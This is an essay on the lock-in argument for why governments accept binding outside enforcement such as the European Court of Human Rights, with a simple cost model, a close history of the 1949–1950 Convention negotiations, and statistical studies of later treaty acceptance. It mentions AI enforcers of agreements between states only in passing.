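# Why governments accept binding outside enforcement against their successors, and whether the same motive could favour an AI enforcer

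## Why a government would bind its successors

Some governments let an outside body judge how they treat people at home, and accept a duty to obey its decisions. The best-known example is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where a private person can bring a case against her own government and the government must comply with the judgment. Binding external enforcement means decisions by an outside body that the state has to obey, either because the law requires it or because the state has no physical means of refusing. One prominent explanation of why governments agree to this is that they want to restrain their successors. Scholars call this lock-in, the use of an outside commitment to keep a present policy or constitution in place. They developed the argument to explain human rights courts and trade agreements, but it also applies to newer proposals to let AI systems enforce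 agreements between states.

In most treaties, states exchange concessions. One lowers its tariffs because another lowers its own, or scraps missiles because its rival does. A human rights treaty involves no obvious exchange of this kind. If Portugal promises to treat its prisoners decently, Norway is no richer and hardly any safer, and Norway's promise does as little for Portugal. Moravcsik points out in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) that states almost never use their right to complain about one another under such treaties. Individuals bring the complaints. In Europe, these have led governments to change rules on wiretapping, prisons, military discipline, press censorship and even building permits. The judges, most of whom were not chosen by the government being judged, can find fault with a law even if an elected parliament passed it properly.

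### The lock-in argument

The argument originated outside human rights, in the study of American government agencies, many of which look designed to work badly. The political scientist Terry Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, describes public institutions as structures that the winners of a political fight impose on the losers, who cannot walk away as they could from a bad business deal. But the winners hold office only for a time. In an earlier passage, quoted in de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), Moe warns that "tomorrow opposing interests may gain control", with every legal right to wreck what the winners built. So the winners write the agency's mandate in rigid detail, fill its posts with professionals who will defend their own autonomy, keep politicians' oversight to a minimum and give the courts a larger role. These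 measures make the agency clumsier and restrict even those who designed it, but the winners accept this because the agency is then more likely to outlast their time in office.

These precautions work only where laws are hard to repeal. In the United States, many people can block a new law, so a law that passes tends to stay. In a parliamentary system, a majority that can pass any law can also repeal any law. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, quotes Moe's point that a parliamentary government cannot commit later governments to a structure, because they will have full authority to destroy it. If such a government fears that its successor (whoever governs next, by election, coup or otherwise) may want to undo what it did, it has a reason to look for something a later majority cannot simply vote away, and a treaty with a court attached may be one option.

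Moravcsik applied the idea to international politics. In his account, a government that sets up an international court delegates to it the authority to decide cases, which goes well beyond promising to follow rules. One of the two things the government weighs is the sovereignty cost, the freedom of action it loses by accepting outside enforcement, including while it is still in office. Delegating to judges reduces that freedom even at home. In the sixty years before the New Deal, American federal judges obstructed reforms that Congress wanted. Foreign judges are likely to reduce it more, because a common list of rights will match no country's traditions exactly, and a single court that interprets the list for everybody has to override local peculiarities to keep its rulings consistent.

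The opposing consideration is political uncertainty, a government's doubt about who will hold power later and what they will do with it. A governing party whose opponents might ban it, imprison its members or stop holding elections has much to gain from a court that would still bind those opponents if they took power.

An international court has no police. Moravcsik argues that its judgments restrain would-be autocrats mostly by making a breach of the democratic order conspicuous, which gives people at home, and perhaps some abroad, a clear occasion to resist it. This mechanism is modest, and it seems better suited to a government that dismantles democracy by legal steps, as in interwar Italy and Germany, than to officers who have already closed the courts and the newspapers.

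If this argument is right, new democracies should press for such courts. Established democracies, those that have been democratic without a break for a generation or more, should resist them, because a court would sometimes strike down their laws and would add little to their existing stability. Dictatorships should resist them too. Moravcsik adds that established democracies have an interest in democratic neighbours, which are less threatening, so they may well support declarations of rights, and even enforcement, provided that enforcement is optional for themselves.

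### The conditions for lock-in, and the case of Mexico

None of this depends on the policy being a liberal one. Moravcsik gives three general conditions under which governments should make commitments of this sort:

- The government fears future political uncertainty at home.
- A consensus of foreign governments supports its position.
- International cooperation helps to induce domestic groups to support keeping the present policy.

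An outside body is useful for binding successors only if the people who run it want roughly what the present government wants. Otherwise, the government hands control of its policy to people who will change it.

His example from trade is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which came into force between Mexico, the United States and Canada in 1994. Mexico gained relatively few economic concessions, so many analysts concluded that its government mainly wanted to make its turn towards open markets believable by protecting it against later backsliding. All the conditions held. People doubted that the reforms would last, the American and Canadian governments' views on trade were closer to the Mexican government's than to those of Mexico's protectionists, and breaking the agreement unilaterally looked damaging. The analysts' inference relies heavily on how lopsided the bargain was,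 though, and a government that mainly wanted to impress foreign investors might have accepted the same terms.

Autocrats can also use international commitments to protect their rule. The nineteenth-century Holy Alliance united monarchs against liberal and national movements at home and abroad, and Moravcsik reads Eastern European communist governments' support for the Warsaw Pact in a similar way. These governments feared for their legitimacy at home and wanted outside help to stay in power.

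### Rival explanations

Explanations that compete with lock-in make different predictions about which states will join first. Realists, who explain international politics by the distribution of power, hold that strong states push weak ones into human rights agreements. The political scientist Jack Donnelly, for instance, attributed much of the Inter-American human rights system to the dominance of the United States. If realists are right, democratic great powers should lead the campaign for binding enforcement, small states should resist it to protect their sovereignty, and agreements should multiply when a few states hold most of the power.

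Another school, which Moravcsik labels ideational, holds that governments accept human rights law because they come to believe in it, with campaigning organisations and activist networks doing much of the persuading. On this view, the most firmly democratic countries should lead, since they hold the values most deeply, and newer democracies should follow as they absorb them. Scholars often combine this account with the one based on power, arguing that citizens' ideals shape what powerful democracies want and that those democracies then use their power to spread the result. Both versions imply that established democracies should be among the first to support enforcement. The lock-in argument implies that they should be among the last, so the order of support is a test between these explanations. In the 1949–1950 negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights, newly restored democracies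 led the support for binding enforcement and Britain resisted it.

Signalling is much harder to distinguish from lock-in. *Locking in Democracy*, by the legal scholar Ginsburg, describes a foreign investor who believes a government's promise not to seize her capital but suspects that the government will be out of office before she has earned the money back. A bilateral investment treaty helps because it lets her take a dispute to international arbitration, whoever is in power by then. *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization* (Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse, 2013) applies similar reasoning to human rights. A new government joins a demanding institution to convince its nervous citizens, as well as foreign states and firms, that it is serious about its reforms. A treaty without real enforcement would not convince them, because a government with bad intentions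 could sign it just as readily.

A third proposed motive is inducement. Established democracies offer new ones financial aid, or the prospect of membership in a more exclusive organisation, in return for joining human rights treaties and organisations. The European Union, for example, all but requires applicants to join various of these first. Realists could count some of this as pressure from strong states, although it takes the form of a reward.

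Lock-in, signalling and inducement are hard to tell apart because each gives new democracies a special reason to join institutions with high sovereignty costs. Hafner-Burton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe any of these motives directly. Governments may also have several at once. Ginsburg, Chernykh and Elkins (2008) conclude in *Commitment and Diffusion* that incorporating international law into national constitutions helps democracies both to lock in particular policies and to build trust and improve their reputation abroad.

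So a list of who joined, and when, can count against the realist and ideational accounts without establishing lock-in. Confidential papers are better evidence, if they show whether ministers were worried about a domestic enemy or hoping for a loan. The terms a government fights for may also help. A government that wants to send a signal needs an audience when it signs, whereas one afraid of its successors cares about what happens after it has gone. The second should therefore insist on compulsory jurisdiction, a court's power to hear cases against a state without asking its consent each time. It should also insist on individual petition, the right of a private person to bring a case against a state before an international body, because neighbouring states may be unwilling to complain about a future tyranny. And it should want exit, a state's lawful withdrawal from the treaty, to be slow or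 difficult. The test is imperfect, because a government sending a signal may also want exit to be difficult, since a commitment that is easy to escape makes a poor signal.

### A simple model

The weighing that Moravcsik describes fits on one line. The model here is this text's own illustration, with invented numbers. A government joins if

e[pB − (1 − p)C] > K

where p is the chance that a hostile rival governs next, B is the loss the present government would suffer if that rival were unchecked, and C is the cost of being checked oneself. The present government or a friendly successor bears C with probability 1 − p. The letter e stands for the chance that enforcement works. It multiplies both terms because a court that works will check whoever happens to be in office. K is the fixed cost of joining, such as the political effort of getting the treaty ratified.

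Take B = 100 and K = 5 throughout.

| Government | p | C | pB | (1 − p)C | Difference | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New democracy | 0.3 | 20 | 30 | 14 | 16 | If e is above about 0.31 |
| Established democracy | 0.05 | 20 | 5 | 19 | −14 | Never |
| Dictatorship | 0.3 | 120 | 30 | 84 | −54 | Never |

For the new democracy the term in brackets is 16, so the condition is 16e > 5, and a court that works about a third of the time is good enough. For the other two states the term is negative, so the better the court works, the more they lose by joining. Support therefore comes from the middle of the range between dictatorship and settled democracy, and the states at both ends refuse. The settled democracy refuses because it has little to fear from its successors. The dictatorship may have plenty to fear from its successors, but it refuses because it would be the court's first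 and most frequent defendant.

The dictatorship refuses because C is large, and the size of C depends on what the outside body enforces. A king who joins an alliance to defend thrones has a low C, so under the formula he would sign. Under the same formula, a dictator would sign a human rights treaty if he thought his fall likely enough. With C at 120 and a court that always works, the tipping point is a p of about 0.57. He would have a reason to sign, since a ruler who is losing power may need protection from the people he used to imprison.

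The weakest assumption is that e, the probability that the court holds a government to its obligations, is the same for the government and the rival it fears. A law-abiding government will probably obey a court more faithfully than that rival. Suppose the new democracy in the table knows that the court would hold it to its obligations 90 per cent of the time. Its total expected cost is then 0.9 × 14 plus the fixed cost of 5, or 17.6. Accepting the court is worthwhile only if the probability that it would hold the rival to its obligations is above 0.59, nearly twice the original threshold. Sánchez-Cuenca states the general proposition that the more a government needs a commitment, the less likely the commitment is to solve its problem. An enforcer that no later government could override would remove the gap by pushing both probabilities towards 1, but the government would then bear the full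 sovereignty cost.

The model also treats the rival as a fixed threat, but rivals can strike bargains. De Figueiredo developed a formal version of Moe's argument in which two groups compete repeatedly for office. When the electoral outlook is fairly certain, only the side with poor prospects insulates its programmes. This agrees with the formula, because a weak party in office faces a high p. But he also found that greater uncertainty can make cooperation easier, contrary to what earlier writers had supposed. Two parties that both expect to be in and out of office may leave each other's programmes alone because each knows it will have its own turn in opposition, so they do not need a foreign court. This truce depends on there being another turn, so a rival who intends to abolish elections cannot credibly offer it. Lock-in is therefore a more plausible motive where the feared successor would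 end elections than where the parties merely disagree about policy.

### Binding oneself and binding others

Writers on this subject usually cite Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster notes in *Ulysses Unbound* that many writers have understood constitutions in this way, as a political community's protection against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. The general term is precommitment, which means consenting now to action that others will take later, even if a later government objects.

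The comparison with Ulysses has a serious flaw. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, observes that Ulysses was already the captain of an obedient crew when he gave the order. A scattered population with no agreed way of making decisions cannot give orders to anybody. Holmes adds that even Elster now accepts that the story does little to explain constitutions. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the order or the one now begging them to untie him. The question is harder when one government binds another, because the government asking to be released may be made up of different people and may have won an election.

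Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes between a government binding others and a government binding itself. In his example of the first, a devout government writes into the constitution that shops must close on Sundays. It already wanted them closed, so apart from giving up the chance to change its mind, it has bound only shopkeepers and later governments. In his example of the second, a government adds a constitutional ban on subsidies to public enterprises. Nobody had believed its threats to let loss-making firms fail, and the ban makes those threats credible by removing an option the government would have been tempted to use. The ban binds its successors as well.

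A government that accepts a human rights court is usually binding both itself and others. In the model, C measures how far the government binds itself, and B is what it hopes to gain by binding others. The balance between the two affects whether the arrangement is defensible. Few democrats will object to binding would-be tyrants. But a government that binds an ordinary opposition with a different economic policy takes a decision away from future voters, and for this reason Sánchez-Cuenca finds constitutional balanced-budget rules and independent central banks hard to justify. A government can have the same reason to lock in its policies against either kind of successor. Mexico's protectionists might have won a fair election and reversed the trade reforms, and on the lock-in reading, NAFTA was meant to stop them.

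A government can also benefit from binding itself when it has no successor to fear. A government that cannot easily default borrows at lower interest, and Holmes uses this to show that the powerful may accept limits for their own advantage. The standard historical case is seventeenth-century England, where limits on the crown eventually made royal promises to repay loans believable. Moe objects that the kings, though they gained in the long run, fought these limits, and that it took violence and revolution to settle the matter. What later looks like a ruler's precommitment may therefore have been a limit his opponents forced on him.

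### Why go outside the country

A government that wants to bind its successors could first try its own constitution. In *The Constitutionalization of Democracy*, Ginsburg and Versteeg find in data across countries that putting democratic rules into the constitution is correlated with higher levels of democracy. This does not show that the rules are the cause, and they warn that some such rules can do harm, particularly where the military plays a large part in politics.

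Domestic safeguards can be undermined by the people they are meant to stop. Ginsburg argues that a determined majority can intimidate judges or alter their jurisdiction, and can bribe or capture an independent agency. An international court, by contrast, answers to no single country. A treaty also binds the state rather than the government of the day, so a change of rulers does not cancel it. Ginsburg gives the example of a dam that communist Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build together. After communism fell, the project no longer made economic or environmental sense, and Czechoslovakia itself broke up. In 1997 the International Court of Justice nevertheless held that the treaty obligation remained, which meant that Hungary's communists had unintentionally committed a democratic government to the project.

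According to Ginsburg, an outside commitment can bind a government in several ways. It can provide information that the government doesn't control. A state that joins the International Whaling Commission, partly to please its environmentalists, gives them access to independent scientific data on catches. A commitment can also create consequences for breaking a promise. Italy guaranteed autonomy to the German speakers of South Tyrol in a 1946 agreement with Austria, and in 1960 Austria took a complaint to the United Nations General Assembly. An Italian statute would not have given the South Tyroleans this ally. Finally, a commitment can take the decision out of the government's hands. Argentina did this when it tied the peso to the US dollar, which left its monetary policy to Americans who had no reason to consider Argentine elections. But the tie depended on Argentine law, and Argentina abandoned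 it in 2002.

Relying on international enforcement has its own risks. Enforcement often depends on whether other states will choose to punish a breach years later, when alliances and the balance of power may have shifted, and a group that wants to entrench its policy cannot know that in advance. The outside body may also pursue its own aims. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that in delegation of any kind, giving the delegate more independence makes the commitment more credible, but also makes the delegate more likely to use its power against whoever appointed it. Easy exit limits this danger but weakens the commitment. In the United States, Ginsburg notes, the president can end a treaty alone, even though the Senate had to consent to it. Because such a treaty is easy to leave, it is politically easy to accept but does little to bind a successor.

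## The European Convention on Human Rights, 1949-1950

Moravcsik based his version of the lock-in argument on the negotiation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Western European governments drafted the treaty between August 1949 and November 1950 at the Council of Europe, which they had just founded. They agreed fairly easily that there should be a list of rights, but disagreed about who could enforce it. Their positions on enforcement are rare evidence of which states wanted outside enforcement of their own conduct.

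### From the Assembly's plan to the signed treaty

The Council had a Consultative Assembly of parliamentarians, some of them from opposition parties, which could only make recommendations. The Committee of Ministers, where the governments sat, made the decisions. The push for a treaty came from the Assembly. Two of its members, Pierre-Henri Teitgen and Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, led the effort, according to *The Assembly's role in creating the Convention*, an account by the Assembly itself, now called PACE. Teitgen was a French lawyer and former minister who had fought in the Resistance. Maxwell Fyfe was a British Conservative MP who had been a prosecutor at the Nuremberg trials, where the two men met.

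On 8 September 1949 the Assembly adopted its committee's plan by 64 votes to 1, with 21 abstentions. Teitgen's *Draft Convention for the protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950) gives the text. A person who had tried every remedy at home could petition a European Commission of Human Rights. The Commission would reject ill-founded petitions, investigate the others and try to settle them. If it failed, it would publish a report on the facts, and either the Commission or any member state could take the case to a court of nine judges. The court could find fault with statutes as well as officials' acts.

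The governments disagreed about two features of this plan, compulsory jurisdiction and individual petition. If the lock-in argument is right, a government that fears its successors should insist on both. Without compulsory jurisdiction, a government could decline to appear before the judges, and a committee of ministers would deal with complaints against it instead.

The ministers moved slowly. They handed the plan to a committee of legal experts, who met in February 1950, produced several alternative drafts and said that the choice between them was political. The experts also tried to exempt legislation from the court's review, which would have made the court nearly useless against a dictator who governs by statute. Maxwell Fyfe's committee called the exemption unacceptable. Senior officials met in June and could not agree either, but they dropped the exemption and proposed a compromise.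 On 24 June Maxwell Fyfe wrote to the ministers that his committee was inclined to accept a court with optional jurisdiction but considered individual petition essential.

He lost that point as well. The ministers made both features optional, so each state could accept either, both or neither by separate declaration. They also removed a clause on free elections. Governments signed the Convention in Rome on 4 November 1950, and it came into force in September 1953.

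### Which governments wanted enforcement

Moravcsik compared the positions of seventeen states, treating a government as a supporter only if it wanted both features to be mandatory. He classed states as established democracies if they had been continuously democratic since before 1920, and as new democracies if their continuous democracy began between 1920 and 1950. Undemocratic domestic government broke a state's continuity, but foreign occupation did not. Norway therefore counted as an established democracy, while France counted as a new one because of the Vichy regime.

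| Group | Wanted both features mandatory | Opposed one or both, or stood outside |
|---|---|---|
| New democracies | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Established democracies | Belgium | Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Dictatorships and unstable states | None | Greece, Turkey; Portugal and Spain took no part |

Some of these entries need qualifying. Belgium at first sided with the other established democracies but changed its position late in the talks. Luxembourg sometimes abstained instead of voting against. West Germany took an active part but had no vote yet. Austria did not join the Council until 1956.

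The pattern is still the opposite of what the realist and ideational accounts predict. Britain, the strongest democracy in the negotiations, was also the firmest opponent, and the United States was absent. Moravcsik found no record of a powerful state threatening or paying another to accept stronger enforcement. He also found little sign of persuasion, since hardly any government changed its mind.

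He also checked several simpler explanations. Colonies do not explain the split, because Britain and the Netherlands had them and opposed enforcement, while France and Belgium had them and supported it. Nor does German invasion, because among the invaded countries France and Belgium wanted mandatory enforcement while the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway did not. Nor does enthusiasm for a united Europe, because two opponents of enforcement, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, were keener on unity than two supporters, Ireland and Iceland. Simmons, in *Why Commit?*, proposes a legal explanation for British resistance. Judges in a common-law country build up the law case by case, and a treaty full of general rights fits badly into such a system. This may partly explain British resistance, but Ireland had inherited the common law and supported enforcement, and the other five established democracies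 that opposed it had civil-law systems or something close to them.

Simmons objects more seriously to how Moravcsik coded stability, although she finds the European case persuasive and aims her criticism mainly at extending it to later treaties. His new democracies are states that were firmly democratic during the talks "and remained so thereafter". He supports his treatment of Greece and Turkey partly by noting that both later returned to dictatorship, which the negotiators could not have known. Simmons allows that later instability may be a fair guide to what politicians sensed at the time. But rulers often resist rights because they say rights will cause unrest, and if those warnings are sometimes correct, the coding confuses cause and effect.

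She adds that it is hard to tell an unstable non-democracy from an imperfect democracy that badly wants to secure its gains. This distinction matters for Greece, whose government had just fought a civil war against communists and had as much reason as any in Europe to fear its successors. Its opposition counts against the lock-in argument if Greece was an unstable new democracy, but supports the argument if Greece was not yet a democracy. Moravcsik has reasons for the second reading that do not depend on hindsight. Emergency measures were still in force, and observers at the time thought that the army's role and the weakness of the courts limited democracy in both Greece and Turkey.

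The 1920 cut-off also affects the result. Ireland had been democratic since 1922, so it missed the established group by about two years. No extremist party there was close to power. If we move Ireland to the established democracies and Greece and Turkey to the new ones, five of seven new democracies favour enforcement, against two of eight established ones. The relationship still holds, but it is no longer almost perfect.

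The evidence is also better for the court than for individual petition. By the time governments discussed individual petition, most could see that it would be optional, and Moravcsik acknowledges that their real views on it are harder to make out. He names only Britain, Greece and perhaps the Netherlands as the main sceptics. The clean division in the table is therefore mostly over the court. His reading has been easier to check since December 2025, when the eight volumes of negotiating records became free and searchable online, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *The official edition of the “Preparatory Work” is now available* (2025).

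### Fear of fascism and communism

The speeches in the Assembly fit the lock-in argument well. Teitgen named fascism, Hitlerism and communism as the great threats to democracy. The Communists were then the most popular party in France, and he spoke of the "abominable temptation" to give up freedom for a little more bread. An Italian delegate, Benvenuti, made perhaps the most ambitious proposal for central institutions and argued that totalitarian movements were especially dangerous where democracy had not yet taken root. A German delegate wanted a treaty obliging members to come to one another's aid, apparently by force, if one of them lost its freedom at home.

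Critics asked why a group of democracies needed such a treaty. Maxwell Fyfe replied that it would provide "a system of collective security against tyranny and oppression". The term "collective security" comes from military alliances, but the danger he had in mind was a member's own government.

Some of the speakers worried as much about their neighbours as about their own successors. Teitgen later recalled that in 1949 Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, told him European integration was necessary to restrain Germany as well as the Soviet Union. Teitgen said this convinced him to work for the Council of Europe. Restraining future Germans did not require locking in French policy, and a treaty that bound only Germany would have served that aim just as well. The Assembly's standing committee wrote in November 1949 that a main purpose of the Convention was to give members confidence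 in one another's democracy, which is closer to an ordinary exchange between states than the lock-in argument allows.

A bigger difficulty is that the speakers were parliamentarians talking in public, where a politician who wants a court for some narrower reason will still mention Hitler. Confidential papers would be more convincing, but the only ones Moravcsik uses are British, drawn from published studies. His best evidence on motive therefore comes from a government that refused enforcement. It shows in detail why a secure democracy saw no point in a court, but it cannot show that French, Italian or German ministers privately wanted one because they feared who might replace them.

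### Why Britain saw costs and no benefit

The British government was happy to declare rights but did not want anyone to enforce them. W. E. Beckett, the Foreign Office legal adviser who had started Britain's participation, thought a well-drafted convention very important but was "dead against" an international court open to people who thought themselves wronged. Lord Jowitt, who as Lord Chancellor headed the judiciary and sat in the Cabinet, thought the draft so vague that nobody could guess how a foreign tribunal would interpret it. He wrote that any student of British legal institutions "must recoil from this document with a feeling of horror".

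Officials gave small examples when they had to say what might go wrong. Jowitt complained that a future government could not detain people without trial in an emergency, that the Home Secretary could not ban fascist or communist demonstrations, and that judges could not jail litigants who threw eggs at them. A ministerial brief predicted lawsuits from "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type". British representatives even resisted the clause on free elections, apparently because somebody might use it to challenge the British voting system.

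British ministers seem to have believed sincerely that the Convention would trouble Britain less than any other country. In 1947 a junior Foreign Office minister told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that Britain's record was extremely good. In a 1950 paper, the Foreign Office advised the Cabinet that the listed rights matched existing law in all but a few trivial cases.

Moravcsik argues that Britain had almost nothing to gain from binding enforcement. French, Italian and German politicians could imagine an extremist party winning power, and they were prepared to accept some awkward judgments in return for a check on it. Britain had so few extremists that the worst officials could imagine was extremists bringing a case. In the notation of the earlier model, C was small, but p was so close to zero that even a small cost was enough to decide Britain against enforcement. This also explains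 why arguments that were available everywhere, such as the sovereignty of parliament, were decisive only in some countries. France and Italy had parliaments with equally strong traditions.

Britain could have stayed out, and for a long time the government considered opposing the treaty, but it decided against this for reasons of foreign policy. Since 1948 ministers had wanted to strengthen continental democracies against communism, and a Foreign Office paper said it would be almost indefensible to refuse a convention that nearly all the other members accepted. The government therefore worked to weaken the treaty in the negotiations. On Attlee's direct instruction, the delegation pressed for both features to be optional. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told the negotiators to veto mandatory individual petition even if Britain stood alone.

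The optional clauses ended the dispute because governments that wanted a court could accept it, and the others could sign a treaty that nobody would enforce against them. The British Cabinet then agreed unanimously to sign, and in March 1951 Britain became the first state to ratify. Jowitt was still uneasy and foresaw that a later government "might be forced to concede" the court's jurisdiction. Britain also sought a clause allowing any state to withdraw at six months' notice. The Attlee government was thinking about its successors too, but it wanted them to be able to withdraw.

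### A court as an alarm

Most of the negotiators expected the court to work as Moravcsik describes, by prompting resistance at home rather than by force from abroad. Guyomar (2025), president of the court, quotes Teitgen's speech explaining this. Teitgen said that democracies do not become Nazi states overnight. He argued that freedoms disappear one at a time while the public grows used to it, so there must be a conscience somewhere that will "sound the alarm".

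The Assembly's plan suited this purpose. The Commission would publish its reports when a settlement failed, and the court would deliver its findings in open session. Individual petition mattered even more, since people inside the country would be the first to notice a problem. British officials understood the mechanism and disliked it. They feared that the Convention would give groups at home something to organise around, though they had little fear of foreign interference.

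Teitgen's favourite example is not very encouraging. He asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of Giacomo Matteotti, the socialist deputy whom Fascists killed in 1924. The murder was already a national scandal. Opposition deputies walked out of parliament and newspapers attacked the government, but the king left Mussolini in office. Italians knew of the danger, and the people with the power to act on it chose not to. A foreign judgment might have emboldened them to act, but an outside warning helps most where the public has not yet noticed the danger, or where officials are looking for a lawful reason to refuse an order.

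### Conservatives against governments of their own day

Moravcsik describes lock-in as something governments do to their successors, but Maxwell Fyfe, who gave the project its best slogan, was in opposition. Duranti (2017) uses facts like this to build a different history in *The Conservative Human Rights Revolution*. In his account, conservatives in Britain and France turned to Europe for what they were losing at home. Labour had won the British election of July 1945, and three months later communists and socialists won a majority in the French constituent assembly. French Catholics wanted international guarantees of parents' rights over religious education. Some also hoped that a European court would free or retry Frenchmen convicted of collaborating with the Germans.

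In Britain the target was the Attlee government. Duranti's *Curbing Labour's totalitarian temptation* quotes a private 1948 memorandum in which Maxwell Fyfe wrote that the legal power of the British executive was now, in theory, as great as that of Hitler's and Mussolini's regimes. He thought another Conservative defeat would certainly mean "the eclipse of democracy in this country". The wartime emergency controls that Labour had kept alarmed him, and he saw independent judges as the remedy. He therefore counted a planned economy under an elected Labour government as part of the tyranny against which he wanted collective security.

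Labour politicians drew the same conclusion about what the treaty was for. One Labour delegate reminded the Assembly that the American Supreme Court had struck down New Deal laws. In the vote of September 1949, most of his Labour colleagues abstained, and a Labour MP cast the only vote against. The Turks also abstained, as did some French and Belgian Catholics, who wanted the text to include parental rights over education. When the draft reached the Cabinet on 1 August 1950, Stafford Cripps, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, objected that Conservatives could use the court to attack planning regulations. Duranti counts this suspicion among the greatest obstacles to British support. Moravcsik gives Cripps's objection much less weight, because left-wing parties elsewhere shared it and the drafters largely addressed it by narrowing the rights.

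The Convention's text partly supports Moravcsik. The clauses most useful against a socialist government would have been the right to property and the right of parents to choose their children's education, and neither was in the Convention signed in 1950. A protocol added both in 1952, along with free elections. But Duranti's history suggests a rival explanation that Moravcsik's table does not rule out. In 1950 social democrats led the governments of Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, all of which opposed mandatory enforcement. They led none of the seven governments that supported it. Among the thirteen democracies, the governing party therefore fits the positions governments took as well as the length of democratic rule does. Each explanation has one exception, Luxembourg for party and Belgium for length of democratic rule. Party fits less well outside that group, since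 Greece and Turkey opposed enforcement but had no socialist governments.

When the Conservatives returned to power in October 1951, they could have bound every later Labour government by accepting the court and individual petition, but they accepted neither. This counts against a purely partisan reading of their earlier support. Casey and Zhu (2025), in *Revisiting the British Origins of the European Convention on Human Rights*, add that Churchill's ministers considered leaving the Convention and that Maxwell Fyfe later abandoned his support for individual petition. They write for a think tank and want to show that leaving today would betray no British legacy, but Duranti, who has no such purpose, also reports the refusal. The Conservatives wanted an outside check while somebody else was in office and lost interest once it would have applied to them. An opposition's enthusiasm for a court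 is weak evidence of what it will do in government, because it benefits from the court immediately and gives up no sovereignty until it wins an election.

### Who accepted the court, and when

Because both features were optional, each government had to decide after 1950 whether to accept them. These decisions are a second, harder test, since a declaration, unlike a negotiating position, commits a state. The years below come from the Council of Europe's *Declarations made pursuant to former Articles 25 and 46*.

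| State | Position in 1950 | Accepted individual petition | Accepted the court's jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | For | 1953 | 1953 |
| Belgium | For | 1955 | 1955 |
| West Germany | For | 1955 | 1955 |
| Iceland | For | 1955 | 1958 |
| Austria | For | 1958 | 1958 |
| Italy | For | 1973 | 1973 |
| France | For | 1981 | 1974 |
| Sweden | Against | 1952 | 1966 |
| Denmark | Against | 1953 | 1953 |
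| Norway | Against | 1955 | 1964 |
| Luxembourg | Against | 1958 | 1958 |
| Netherlands | Against | 1960 | 1954 |
| United Kingdom | Against | 1966 | 1966 |

The new democracies accepted outside enforcement no earlier than the established ones, whereas they should have gone first if fear of successors drove acceptance. The median year for accepting the court is 1958 for both the six new democracies and the seven established ones. Sweden, which opposed mandatory enforcement in the talks, was the first state to accept individual petition. By the end of 1966, every established democracy had accepted both the court and individual petition, while Italy and France had accepted neither.

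Italy and France are the worst cases for the argument because they had the largest communist parties in Western Europe and supplied several of its most quotable speeches. Moravcsik could reply that he was explaining how the Convention began, and he does say that its later growth probably had other causes. He could also point to West Germany, Austria, Ireland, Iceland and Belgium, which all accepted both features within eight years of signing. But he cannot say that Italy and France were waiting for other countries. By his own account, the signal that a court sends inside one country does not seem to depend on whether others have accepted enforcement, so France could have had that signal in the 1950s whatever Britain did.

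The threat had not gone away either, at least in Italy, where the Communists remained the second-largest party throughout. France may have come to have more to lose by giving up sovereignty. From 1954 to 1962 its army fought a war in Algeria in which it tortured prisoners, and a court open to individuals would have been very inconvenient. That would fit Moravcsik's weighing of advantages and disadvantages, but it doesn't explain why France waited another twelve years after the war to accept the court and nineteen to accept individual petition. A less flattering possibility is that governments supported a strong court in 1950 because Britain was certain to block it, so they could take credit for the proposal without ever having to appear before the judges.

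States could accept the two features for a limited period and then renew their acceptance. A government that wanted to bind its successors would avoid a time limit, since a hostile successor could escape by letting the declaration lapse. Yet Germany, which had the most obvious reason to fear its own future, was still accepting both features for only five years at a time in 1994. Ireland, with much less to fear, had accepted them in 1953 without any time limit.

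## Which governments later accepted human rights courts and treaties

The dates when the founding states accepted the Strasbourg court fit the lock-in argument badly, but thirteen countries are too few to be strong evidence. The following decades provide more cases, because dictatorships fell in southern Europe in the 1970s, in much of Latin America in the 1980s and in eastern Europe from 1989. Each new government had to decide which courts and treaties to join. If the pattern of 1950 was general, these governments should have accepted strong institutions more readily than either settled democracies or dictatorships did.

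Three statistical studies have tested for this pattern in large samples, with conflicting results. Simmons found little sign of lock-in across six United Nations treaties, while Hafner-Burton and colleagues found a good deal across 93 treaties and organisations. In *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, the political scientist Daniel Hill found strong support for lock-in when governments decided whether to accept two regional human rights courts, but very little when they decided whether to ratify one of the UN treaties. In the table below, a country-year is one country observed for one year.

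| Study | Sample | What it measured | Measure of democratic insecurity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | All countries with data, 1976 to about 2000; up to 2,669 country-years | Degree of commitment to six UN treaties | Age of the democracy; volatility since 1945; improvement over five years | Oldest democracies commit most to the main treaty; volatility and improvement have almost no effect |
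| Hafner-Burton and colleagues | 173 countries, 1945–2000; 6,157 country-years | Sovereignty costs of the institutions a state joined each year | A move towards democracy within five years | Democratising states accept roughly double the costs, by the study's own estimate |
| Hill | 41 European states, 1950–1998; 29 states in the Americas, 1969–2004 | Acceptance of the regional court's jurisdiction | A middling democracy score; a rise in the score over one to five years | Acceptance is most likely in the middle of the scale, most clearly in the Americas |

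### Treaties that ask mainly for promises

The main treaty in Simmons's study is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which came into force in 1976. It lists almost the same rights as the European Convention but has no court. A UN committee monitors compliance, largely through reports that governments write about themselves. The committee can consider an individual's complaint only if the state has separately agreed, and even then its findings are not binding.

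Simmons gave each state a score from 0 to 6. A state earned one point for signing the Covenant or two for ratifying it. It could earn four more by signing and ratifying the protocol on individual complaints, letting other states file complaints against it, and ratifying a protocol against the death penalty. She then used three measures of insecurity to test whether insecure democracies scored higher.

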